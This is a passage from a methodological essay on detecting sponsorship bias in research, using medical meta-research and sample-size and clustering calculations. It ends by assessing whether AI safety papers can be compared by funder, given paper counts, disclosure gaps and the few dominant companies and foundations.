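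Oostrom's analysis is probably the best evidence that sponsorship distorts the published record, at least for psychiatric drugs. In these trials, the distortion arose mainly because some of them weren't published. Trial features that Oostrom couldn't observe may explain the rest of the effect. The outcome was measured efficacy, so the analysis can't show what authors wrote about their data.

### A favorable gloss: the statin studies

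The clearest example of separating studies' data from their wording comes from animal research on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, collected 63 articles on whether statins reduce atherosclerosis, the build-up of plaque in arteries, in animals such as rabbits and mice. Companies were the only funders of three studies and shared the funding of 16 others, while 28 had only non-industry funding.

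| | Some industry funding | Non-industry funding | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable conclusions | 18 of 19 (95%) | 21 of 28 (75%) | risk ratio 1.26 (0.99 to 1.60) |
| Favorable results | 9 of 17 (53%) | 18 of 25 (72%) | risk ratio 0.74 (0.44 to 1.23) |
| Average effect | −0.73 | −1.99 | p < 0.001 |

The paper's text gives the industry studies' results as 9 of 19, but two of those 19 studies had no quantitative results, and the ratio of 0.74 is consistent with 9 of 17.

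The last row gives effects in standard deviations, so −1 means that the treated animals had one standard deviation less disease than the controls. The studies without industry funding found benefits almost three times as large, yet they were less likely to conclude in favor of the statin.

Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company gains from modest estimates in animal studies, because an overrated drug leads to expensive human trials that fail. Another explanation is that academics leave their disappointing animal experiments unpublished. Anglemyer, Krauth and Bero tested this in *Industry sponsorship and publication bias among animal studies* (2015) with funnel plots, which chart each study's effect against its precision. Without publication bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the average. Small non-industry studies leaned toward large benefits, while the industry studies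 showed no clear lean.

They then estimated how many studies were missing and filled them in. The non-industry effect fell from −1.99 to −1.25 and the industry effect from −0.73 to −0.58, so the gap between them shrank by almost half, from 1.26 to 0.67. This is a rough estimate, because the filled-in studies are guesses and small studies can find larger effects for reasons other than missing studies. In a second set, 45 studies of statins and bone, the effects didn't differ significantly by funder, but only six of them had industry funding.

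The statin studies aren't closely matched either. Non-industry authors reported randomizing their animals in 20 of 28 studies, compared with 7 of 19 for industry-funded authors. The non-industry studies also compared the statin with another type of drug more often (17 of 28 versus 9 of 19).

Coding only the conclusions of the statin studies would have given a risk ratio of 1.26, close to Cochrane's 1.34, and a reviewer might have inferred that industry studies exaggerate how well statins work. The measured effects differed in the opposite direction. The share of favorable conclusions measures what authors say, which may be what a reviewer wants to know if readers only look at the abstract, but it can't show whether the data are inflated. A comparison paper that codes conclusions should therefore also code the results of the same studies.

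Bias in conclusions may also outlast bias in results. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials reported on research into blood pressure drugs in which biased results had become much less common, while overly positive conclusions about the company's products persisted.

### Effect sizes for the same clinical question

Comparing effect sizes avoids the problem of coding conclusions. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, did this for 509 trials published in JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine between 2013 and 2015. For each trial, they computed the odds ratio of a good outcome on the new treatment against the control, then pooled the odds ratios by funder. One of them extracted the outcomes and hid them before extracting the funding, a sensible precaution against bias in the coding.

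| Trials | Company funding | Nonprofit funding |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.92 | 1.32 |
| With a clinical endpoint | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| With a surrogate endpoint | 3.72 | 1.62 |
| Drug trials with a surrogate endpoint | 4.10 | 1.66 |

Trials with mixed funding had an odds ratio of 1.34, almost the same as nonprofit-funded trials. Among drug trials with a clinical endpoint, meaning an outcome patients experience, such as a stroke or death, the odds ratios didn't differ by funder. The company advantage in drug trials therefore comes mostly from surrogate endpoints, which are stand-ins such as blood tests or scans. These are easier to change, and a checklist of sloppy methods wouldn't detect the advantage they give.

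But these trials tested different kinds of treatment. Drugs were the treatment in 80% of the company-funded trials and 38% of the nonprofit ones. The nonprofit group included 45 trials of behavioral treatments, and the company group included none. Heterogeneity was high (I² ranged from 73% to 96%), and when the two researchers left out the drug trials, the difference between funders was no longer significant. The analysis compares the kinds of research that companies and nonprofits pay for, so it can't isolate the effect of the funding source on results.

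To hold the question fixed, researchers compare funders within each meta-analysis. Nejstgaard and colleagues did this and found a pooled ratio of odds ratios of 0.95, where values below 1 mean larger benefits in company trials. The corresponding ratio for the 509 trials is 1.32 / 1.92 = 0.69. The two analyses cover different trials, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the simplest reading is that most of the gap among the 509 trials comes from differences between the questions studied.

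The largest attempt at matching is the COMFIT study (Commercial Funding in Trials), which produced the preliminary ratio of 0.90. *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, by Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues, describes its design. The COMFIT team asked researchers who had already coded the trials in many meta-analyses, often for other purposes, to share their data. Seven of the 17 data sets came from teams that had never published an analysis of funding. Including these data sets protects the project against publication bias among teams that study funding, which may report its effect only when they find one.

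That ratio covers only 19% of the trials and isn't the planned main analysis. Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO, the Odense research center leading the project, expects the main publication in 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. If the ratio stays near 0.90, company funding is associated with slightly larger benefits even among similar trials. The ratio would still combine the effects of unpublished trials, weak doses of the comparison drug and any distortion of the data.

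Another approach is to recompute meta-analyses without the suspect trials. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests*, did this where they could in a sample of 96 Cochrane meta-analyses of drugs, excluding trials that had industry funding or authors with industry ties. The conclusion about effectiveness reversed in five, which they report as 13.16%. That percentage fits 38 recomputed meta-analyses, although the paper reports 48. In four of the five, a statistically significant benefit became nonsignificant, which would often happen even if the removed trials were unbiased, because fewer patients remain. A fairer test would also count how often the conclusion reverses when the same number of patients is removed at random.

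### What has to match

Two studies are comparable if they match on the following points. The last column gives an example of what a mismatch can do.

| What must match | How to check | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Both studies test the same treatment for the same purpose, ideally within one meta-analysis | Companies back likelier winners, and their trials look better without any distortion |
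| Population | Similar patients (or animals), with similar severity of disease | A sponsor enrolls the patients most likely to respond |
| Comparator | The same alternative, at an adequate dose | A new drug beats a placebo in one trial and has to beat a good drug in the other |
| Outcome measure | The same endpoint and the same rule for calling it favorable | Surrogate endpoints give company drug trials an odds ratio of 4.10 |
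| Date | Similar years, and a similar time since the drug's approval | Early trials overstate a drug and later ones correct it, or registration rules change in between |

Each requirement reduces the number of usable studies. Als-Nielsen's team could use only 25 of the 167 Cochrane reviews they sampled. COMFIT started with 6,841 trials and kept 4,936 after removing duplicates and every meta-analysis in which all the trials had the same type of funding. A matched comparison is impossible when only companies have studied a question.

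## How many studies the design needs

Matching discards studies, so researchers need to know how many must remain. That number depends mainly on how small a difference they want to detect, and it can range from a few dozen to several thousand.

### The calculation for two groups

The calculation needs two error rates. When there is no real difference, a two-sided 5% test still finds one 5% of the time. With 80% power, the test misses a real difference of the chosen size 20% of the time. Both rates are conventions, and some researchers prefer 90% power.

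*Sample size determination across study designs* is a guide for research on medical education, but its formula works for any two proportions. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the number of studies needed in each group as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of favorable studies in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets accounts for chance variation in the two groups.

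Suppose that 57% of unsponsored studies are favorable, slightly below Davidson's 61%, and that the true risk ratio is Cochrane's 1.34 for conclusions:

- The sponsored share is 0.57 × 1.34 = 0.764.
- The difference is 0.194, and its square is 0.0376.
- The chance variation is 0.180 + 0.245 = 0.425.
- The sample size is 7.85 × 0.425 / 0.0376, or about 89 studies in each group.

*Statistical primer*, a guide for heart surgeons by Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), uses a slightly different formula, which gives 92 studies per group. For Cochrane's efficacy ratio of 1.27, the two formulas give 148 and 151.

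| True risk ratio | Sponsored studies that are favorable | Studies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 63% | about 1,160 |
| 1.20 | 68% | about 280 |
| 1.27 | 72% | about 150 |
| 1.34 | 76% | about 90 |
| 1.45 | 83% | about 47 |

As Hickey and colleagues point out, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample, because the formula divides by the difference squared.

Of the five drug-company papers in both 2003 reviews, only Yaphe and colleagues' has at least 90 studies in each group. Small papers can also overstate the differences they find. With 40 studies in each group and 57% of the unsponsored ones favorable, a risk ratio is statistically significant only if it is at least about 1.35. If the true ratio is 1.27, every significant result in such a paper is too high. A review that includes mostly papers with significant results will overstate the ratio too.

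A stricter definition of "favorable" can reduce the number of studies needed if it widens the gap between sponsored and unsponsored studies. Under the treatment-of-choice rule from the 370 drug trials, 51% of sponsored trials and 16% of unsponsored trials were favorable, and 25 studies in each group would be enough to detect that difference. But if only 16% of unsponsored studies were favorable and the risk ratio stayed at 1.34, the design would need about 800 studies in each group.

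Some studies will drop out because they don't name a funder. To allow for this, Hickey and colleagues divide the sample size by the share of studies that remain. If 35% of studies don't report their funding, as in Nejstgaard and colleagues' database, a researcher needs to collect 89 / 0.65 = 137 studies per group. This correction restores the sample size but doesn't remove the bias that arises if studies with undeclared funding differ from the others.

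### Unequal groups

Equal groups are rare, since in most fields one kind of funder pays for most of the research. If there are *r* unsponsored studies for each sponsored one, the unsponsored part of the chance variation shrinks by a factor of *r*, and the formula gives the size of the sponsored group. For a risk ratio of 1.34:

| Sponsored share of the sample | Sponsored studies | Unsponsored studies | Total |
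|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89 | 89 | 178 |
| 25% | 55 | 165 | 220 |
| 10% | 44 | 396 | 440 |
| 5% | 41 | 779 | 820 |

A large unsponsored group can make up for some missing sponsored studies, but not all. Even with unlimited unsponsored studies, the design needs at least 38 sponsored ones, because the chance variation among the sponsored studies remains. In the reverse case, it needs at least 52 unsponsored studies.

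Comparisons of effect sizes have the same problem. Hempel, Miles and colleagues (2013), in *Risk of bias*, simulated 1.5 million meta-analyses to see how often researchers would detect that trials with some feature, such as poor methods, give different results. When a quarter of the trials had the feature, power rarely reached 80%. They concluded that power depends more on the size of the smaller group of trials than on the size of the larger one.

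Variation between trials for other reasons also reduced power a lot. With as much of this variation as in the real sample of trials (I² = 92%), detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations took more than 200 trials.

*Sample size calculation for meta‐epidemiological studies* (Giraudeau, Higgins and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for studies that compare funders within meta-analyses, as Nejstgaard and colleagues did. Power depends mostly on the number of trials per meta-analysis and the share of them with the feature being studied, such as industry funding. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it gives every trial equal weight, so the paper also provides a simulation. Samples are often small, and nearly half of the studies surveyed in *Characteristics of research sample in meta-epidemiological studies* used fewer than 50 systematic reviews.

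### Many studies from one funder

The calculations so far assume that the studies are independent, but studies from one funder usually aren't, because they may test the same product, use the same staff and go through the same approval before publication. If a company has paid for 20 favorable studies, the 21st will probably be favorable too, so it adds less information than a study from a new funder.

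Statisticians know this problem from cluster trials, which assign whole groups of people, such as schools or clinics, to one treatment or another. Sponsorship has the same structure because a company's studies all fall in the sponsored group. The intracluster correlation, *r*, measures how alike the members of a cluster are. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* defines it as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. For sponsorship, *r* is 0 if studies from one funder are no more alike than any others, and 1 if one funder's studies all have the same outcome.

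The loss of information follows from the variance of a sum. Score each study 1 if it is favorable and 0 if not, and call the variance of one score σ². One funder pays for *m* studies. If they were independent, the variance of their total would be *m*σ². Because they are correlated, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of studies adds another *r*σ²:

variance of the total = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

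The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is how much the correlation inflates the variance. With *k* funders that each pay for *m* studies, the *km* studies are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

effective sample size = *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Dividing the top and bottom by *m* gives

effective sample size = *k* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*]

As *m* grows, (1 − *r*)/*m* shrinks toward zero, so the effective sample size approaches *k*/*r* but never exceeds it. Five funders with *r* = 0.2 are worth at most 5 / 0.2 = 25 independent studies:

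| Studies per funder | Total studies | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 14 |
| 20 | 100 | 21 |
| 100 | 500 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 25 |

With five funders, going from 100 studies to 5,000 adds the equivalent of four independent studies, while a sixth funder would add the equivalent of up to five. For AI safety, the number of companies that pay for research therefore matters at least as much as the number of papers.

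The cap of 25 assumes that each funder pays for the same number of studies. If one of the five pays for 80 studies and the others for five each, the 100 studies are worth only about 7 independent ones, because the average mostly reflects one funder.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption. If 76% of sponsored studies are favorable overall, an *r* of 0.2 means that a typical funder's own rate is about 19 percentage points above or below that average. With an *r* of 0.05, the difference is about 10 points, and the cap for five funders rises to 100. In medical cluster trials, *r* is commonly between 0 and 0.1, but it could well be higher for funders if each one tests its own product.

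Ignoring the clustering makes the results look too certain. With 20 studies per funder and *r* = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the correct confidence interval is about 2.2 times as wide (on the logarithmic scale) as the one from the ordinary formula. One of the comparison papers pooled in 2003 covers 48 company-funded trials of steroid creams and ointments. One company paid for 30 of them and another for 18. At *r* = 0.2, those 48 trials provide about as much information as 8 independent ones.

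*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick test of whether a fixed number of clusters can be enough. The number of clusters in each group must exceed *n* × *r*, where *n* is the sample size per group for independent observations and *r* is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Its example is a trial of support workers for new mothers, with 20 teams of midwives in each group. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% takes 385 independent women per group. If *r* is 0.005, two teams per group would pass the test. If *r* is 0.07, the trial needs 27 teams per group, and recruiting more women per team won't help. With 20 teams per group, the smallest difference the trial could detect would be 12 percentage points instead of 10.

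For a risk ratio of 1.34, *n* × *r* is 89 × 0.2 = 17.8, so the design needs at least 18 funders on each side. With 18, each would have to fund 356 studies, compared with 33 each with 20 funders and 6 each with 30. With five funders on each side, the design could detect only a much larger effect, roughly 57% against 90%, a risk ratio of about 1.6.

### Small samples in practice

Clifford, Barrowman and Moher (2002), in *Funding source, trial outcome and reporting quality*, found no association between funding and outcome in 100 randomized trials, 20 from each of five leading medical journals (P = .461). But results favored the new treatment in 30 of the 44 trials funded only by industry and 15 of the 28 funded only by nonprofits. That is a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.90), the same as Cochrane's 2017 ratio for efficacy results.

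With groups of 44 and 28, the chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.27 is only about 27%. The choice of test reduced that chance further. A standard chi-squared test on the paper's whole table, with four kinds of funding and four kinds of outcome, reproduces the P value of .461. The test checks for any difference across 16 cells, several of which contain one trial or none. Comparing only industry with nonprofit trials gives a P value of about .21, which is still far from significant.

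Clifford and colleagues called their paper a pilot study. They wrote that the result could reflect a true absence of association, "inadequate statistical power", incomplete disclosure of funding, or their focus on top journals.

Rulon, Powers and colleagues (2021), in *Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses*, wanted to know whether sponsorship affects reviews of melanoma treatments. Their search found 2,388 records, of which 23 reviews qualified. Industry had funded none of the 23, so no statistical method could compare industry-funded reviews with the others.

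One study compared reviews by whether an author had a conflict of interest. Conclusions favored the treatment in 9 of 12 reviews with a conflicted author and 5 of 11 without one, a risk ratio of 1.65 (0.80 to 3.41). The study reported P = .15, which matches a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test gives .21. Detecting a difference of this size would take about 40 reviews in each group. The study's conclusion that conflicts of interest "did not appear to influence the outcomes" is too strong, because the data are also consistent with favorable conclusions being three times as common in reviews with a conflicted author.

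Small samples can also produce a significant result that is weak evidence. Koepp and colleagues reported in a letter on tacrine, an Alzheimer's drug, that 6 of 7 trials with company support found a clinical benefit, compared with none of 5 without it. An eighth company-supported trial could not be located. A two-sided exact test, which suits small tables, gives P = .015. If one of the five unsupported trials had found a benefit, P would have been .07.

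The size of the tacrine effect is also almost impossible to estimate. Adding the usual half a trial to each cell gives a risk ratio of 9.75, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 141. Since the trials all concern one drug, the company support may have come from only one or two companies. With *r* = 0.2, the trials from a single funder are worth at most five independent studies, however many it pays for.

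*Does a "Level I Evidence" rating imply high quality of reporting*, a survey of orthopedic trials, reports that its sample was underpowered to explore whether funding was linked to the direction of results. Hempel and colleagues recommend treating a null finding as evidence against an effect only if a power calculation shows that the sample could have detected one.

When a team can't reach the required sample size, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the power of the available sample instead. Other options are to pool data with other teams or to narrow the scope so that results vary less. An underpowered study can still be worth publishing, because someone may later combine it with others. To allow this, comparison papers need to publish the counts in every cell, because the BMJ review had to leave out papers without them.

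### How many comparison papers a pooled review needs

At the second level, each comparison paper is one observation. As with funders, adding primary studies to the same few papers eventually stops helping. Under a random-effects model with equally precise papers, the variance of the pooled log ratio is about (τ² + SE²) / *k*, where *k* is now the number of papers, SE reflects the chance error in each paper, and τ reflects the spread of their true ratios.

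If τ = 0.2 and each paper has 50 studies in each group, giving an SE of about 0.15, detecting an average risk ratio of 1.27 with 80% power takes nine papers. It would take six even if every paper were infinitely large. The calculation assumes that the reviewers know τ, which they don't.

A meta-analysis has to estimate τ, which measures how much the true ratio varies between papers, from the scatter of the papers' results. This is hard to do with only a handful of papers. Even if each paper measured its own true ratio perfectly, an estimate of τ from four papers would fall between about 0.3 and 1.8 times the real value in 95% of cases. With 29 papers, as in Cochrane's 2017 pool for conclusions, the range would be 0.7 to 1.3. Chance errors in real papers make the estimates worse.

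The traditional confidence interval, called the Wald interval, ignores this uncertainty. It takes 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, as if τ were known. The Hartung-Knapp interval, whose full name is Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman, differs in two ways. It rescales the standard error according to how much the results actually scatter, and it replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from the t-distribution that grows as the number of papers falls:

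| Comparison papers | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 |
| 3 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 3.18 |
| 6 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 2.26 |
| 29 | 2.05 |

With this interval, the example above needs about eleven papers rather than nine.

Cochrane now recommends the Hartung-Knapp interval when there are more than two studies and the estimate of τ is above zero, and the Wald interval otherwise. According to Cochrane's *Assessing new methods*, it endorsed the new methods in September 2022 because the older ones may mislead, particularly in small meta-analyses, and had built them into its review software by January 2025. Both of its sponsorship reviews predate the change.

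The change would hardly affect the 2017 ratios for efficacy results and conclusions, which rest on 25 and 29 papers. It could matter for the smaller pools. For example, the six papers on whether conclusions agree with results gave a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98. Replacing 1.96 with 2.57 and keeping the same standard error widens that interval to about 0.66 to 1.03, which includes 1, meaning no difference. For the four papers on harms, the multiplier of 3.18 would widen the already imprecise interval to about 0.4 to 4.7. These figures are rough because the full method also rescales the standard error. The recommendation would not apply if the estimate of τ was zero.

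Cochrane's handbook acknowledges that neither the Wald nor the Hartung-Knapp interval is fully satisfactory with few papers. With two or three studies, the Hartung-Knapp interval is often too wide to be useful, and when the studies agree closely, it can be too narrow. The five drug-company papers from 2003 agree closely enough that the estimate of τ is zero, so the current rule is to use the Wald interval, which is 1.21 to 1.41. The Hartung-Knapp interval would be 1.18 to 1.44.

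Reviewers with few papers can also use a fixed-effect method such as Mantel-Haenszel. The handbook says this method estimates the average more robustly when there are few studies, but it ignores any differences between them. Reviewers can also list each paper's counts and ratio without pooling them into an average. The handbook lists not pooling as a legitimate choice when results vary a lot, especially when they point in different directions.

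A field with only two or three comparison papers would probably gain more from a single large comparison than from pooling those papers. If researchers collect the primary studies and code them all by the same rules, they don't need to estimate how much methods differ between comparison papers. They still need enough funders in each group they compare.

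## Funding statements and numbers of papers in AI safety

AI safety has thousands of papers, which seems like enough for a comparison by sponsor that needs about 90 in each group. It is harder to find out who funded them and whether the company-funded papers come from more than a few companies.

### Counting the papers

Published counts of AI safety papers range from about 1,200 to about 56,000, mostly because they define the field differently. The largest comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 English-language articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024 include 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

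ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety research, because the field has no dedicated journal and no standard category in research databases. It chose a very broad definition and trained a model to find matching articles, some of which are false positives. The ten most prolific companies in its data include Bosch, which presumably publishes on the safety of driving systems rather than language models.

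Three narrower counts used language models to sort papers by title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, which review papers much as medical journals do. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers ten conferences, including three on ethics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) started from papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities.

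| Count | Period | What counted as safety | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2019–2024 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | about 56,000 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | Safety of the most advanced systems, including misalignment | 2,328 |
| Silva | 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 2,182 |
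| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 – March 2025 | Making models safer or more reliable, before or after release | 1,178 |

The two conference counts have different totals but similar percentages. In 2025, safety papers made up 6.1% of accepted papers at the three conferences and 6.4% at the ten. Nobody seems to have checked whether the two classifiers picked the same papers.

Of the 2,328 papers, 2,113 date from 2024 or later and only 114 from 2019 to 2022. A data set of AI papers that ends in 2022 therefore misses almost all of this research.

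Conference counts also miss workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work according to the LessWrong post. Companies publish much of their research on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the open database they used, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' sites. They left out system cards, in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. Companies judge their own products most directly in these documents, so anyone comparing conclusions by sponsor would have to decide whether to count them as studies.

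The clearest split by type of author also comes from Strauss and colleagues, who assigned 383 of the 1,178 papers to the companies and 795 to the universities. Many papers have authors from both, so they also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' affiliations. A paper with two OpenAI employees among four authors counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This lowers the totals to 255 for the companies and 438 for the universities. Their sample did not include nonprofits or government bodies.

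By these numbers, the design looks feasible. If every paper were independent, 255 company papers would be more than enough to detect a risk ratio of 1.34.

### What papers disclose

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, come closest to a census of AI research funding. They used 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, up to 2022, listed in Scopus, a database that extracts funders' names mainly from acknowledgments. For funders with more than ten papers, they checked the names by hand and classified as industry any that were neither public nor nonprofit. For the rest, they used fuzzy matching to find names similar to those of 216 known companies. A company with ten or fewer papers whose name resembled none of these would have been counted as non-industry.

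| Recorded funding | Papers | Share | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 10% | 86 |
| Other funders | 25,190 | 51% | 44 |
| None | 19,820 | 40% | 10 |

The three groups add up to the full 49,811, so a paper with both company and public money must have been counted in only one. The last row is a bigger problem for a comparison paper. Gnewuch and Ruas call these papers "non-funded", but somebody paid for the researchers' time and computers, so a careful coder would treat the funding as undeclared. No funder was recorded for 53% of papers at the machine-learning conferences, where much of the safety research appears. NeurIPS is missing from the data because it wasn't in the version of Scopus they used.

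Counting authors' affiliations gives a very different result. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) downloaded papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main publisher in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind language models. They sorted affiliations using patterns such as "Ltd", "University" and company names, and kept 58,687 of 66,924 papers. Of these, 16,226 (27.65%) had at least one author from a company. The share peaked at 36% in 2022 and was more than one in three in 2024. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) sorted 100 papers from EMNLP, one of the largest NLP conferences, and found company authors on 44%.

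Only 11% of the NLP papers that Gnewuch and Ruas examined for 2018 to 2022 acknowledge company funding. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, the share of papers with a company author stayed above 25% in the same years. Differences between the two samples can't explain the whole gap. Employees probably rarely thank their employer for a salary, so a coder who reads only the acknowledgments will put many company papers in the unsponsored group. Affiliations don't show company grants to universities, so a comparison paper needs to use both sources.

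Funding statements show only what authors choose to disclose. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that ACL had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement, although the same authors have to make one when they publish in journals. They suggest a checkbox at submission. NeurIPS, by contrast, has asked authors to declare funding and competing interests since 2020. Conference rules don't cover preprints or company blog posts.

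Research on social media suggests that mandatory disclosure doesn't solve the problem either. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, which all require authors to disclose competing interests. They searched public records for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, three of which also build AI models. Readers could find an industry tie in 20% of the articles, but 49% had one that the journal's rules required authors to disclose. Among the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

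The 49% depends partly on what counts as a tie, since the most common one was having worked with a company's employees, which is much weaker than taking its money. But the figure could also be too low. For the journals' academic editors, Bak-Coleman and colleagues could check CVs as well as public records, and the public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

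Hidden company ties shrink the risk ratio. Suppose AI safety has the same rates, so that 76% of papers with company ties are favorable and 57% of the others are, and the coder sees only the visible ties. Then 29 of every 80 papers in the "independent" group would have a hidden tie, which would raise the group's favorable share to 64% and lower the risk ratio from 1.34 to 1.19. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 210 papers in each group instead of 89.

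Undisclosed ties also occur in writing on AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines an article by 17 authors that called for a high standard of evidence before governments make far-reaching AI policy. Five of them had company roles that the article didn't mention, including a vice president at Meta and cofounders of several AI companies. A later note acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

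InfluenceMapper is software that uses a language model to extract the organizations named in a paper and classify their links to the study and its authors. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* describes a trial on 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. A person then judged which organizations belonged to industry. The same approach should work for AI papers, but it cannot find ties that the authors did not disclose.

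### Kinds of sponsor

"Company" and "other" are too coarse for AI safety, where support takes at least five forms. Each has a rough medical counterpart.

| Support | Medical counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Employees study their employer's model | A drug company runs its own trial | Outsiders often lack the access needed to repeat the study |
| A company gives a grant to a university team | A drug company gives a grant to academic doctors | The funder may also supply the model and the computing power |
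| A philanthropic foundation gives a grant | A medical charity pays for a trial | One foundation dominates, and it has a view on the risks |
| A government institute does the research | A public health agency runs a trial | The institute may need the company's cooperation |
| A company gives compute credits or early access to a model | A drug company supplies free pills | Before release, nobody else can supply the model |

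Research by a company's employees is the easiest to classify. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. A company can therefore hold back an unfavorable study, just as a drug company can leave a trial unpublished. But some employee papers don't study the employer's product. Google DeepMind has less at stake when one of its researchers tests a monitoring method on another developer's open model, so the coder should record whose model each paper studies.

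Company grants to universities can produce a difference between the conclusions of sponsored and unsponsored papers without any pressure on the researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". A company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it, and otherwise leaves them alone. These scientists then publish more and rise faster, and their students may adopt the same methods. In a comparison paper, this would look the same as sponsored researchers changing their conclusions. This is similar to a drug company choosing a promising drug, except that the company selects the researcher.

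Philanthropic funding is harder to classify. Reviewers in medicine usually put charities in the unsponsored group, and Sismondo's argument depends on non-industry money not pushing results in any consistent direction. That assumption is doubtful in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds AI safety research because it considers advanced AI a serious risk, and research finding that the risk is negligible would weaken the case for its grants. Its grantees may still report what they find, and a foundation doesn't lose sales over a bad result. But if foundation-funded papers tend to report larger dangers than company papers do, the comparison can't show which group's results are skewed, so foundation-funded papers should be a separate category.

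Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are probably neutral funders for most purposes. They are less independent when they test models before release, because they need the developer's permission. A meta-analysis comparing conclusions by sponsor could record the institute as the funder and, separately, whether the developer gave it access.

Giving researchers access to an AI model resembles giving them free pills for a drug trial, which Davidson didn't count as sponsorship but Yaphe and colleagues did. Davidson's rule is more defensible in medicine than it would be in AI, because researchers can usually buy a drug that is already on the market, but no one can buy an unreleased model. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically restrict access and require the company's approval to publish. Access that requires such approval is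 closer to paying for the trial than to supplying the pills. Compute credits without conditions are probably a minor influence, though they can run out. Funding databases don't record either kind of support reliably, as Gnewuch and Ruas acknowledge.

### A few companies and one foundation

Under the clustering formula, papers from *k* funders provide at most as much statistical information as *k* / *r* independent papers, where *r* measures how similar papers from the same funder are.

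The LessWrong post has the best data on funders. Its researchers searched the full text of papers for a list of safety organizations and funders, and a language model checked each match. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers had a confirmed link. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120. The next most common philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

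In the table, I apply the formula to these groups and to two of the larger counts, using the funders' actual sizes where known.

| Group | Papers | Worth at *r* = 0.2 | Worth at *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | 232 | 13 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy and the next two foundations | 138 | 6 | 22 |
| Five companies in Strauss and colleagues' sample | 383 | at most 24 | at most 80 |
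| Ten most prolific companies in ETO's data | 1,787 | 38 | 143 |

The totals are slightly too high because a paper with authors from two companies counts twice. The split for the five companies in the third row is unknown, so that row's value is based on an assumption of equal shares, which gives the highest possible value.

For a risk ratio of 1.34, the design needs at least 38 independent sponsored papers, even with unlimited unsponsored ones. At *r* = 0.2, the three developers and the five companies both fall well short. The ten companies in ETO's data just reach the minimum, but only because they include Bosch, IBM and Baidu, and because the definition used is so broad that many of the papers have little to do with the risks that OpenAI or Anthropic write about.

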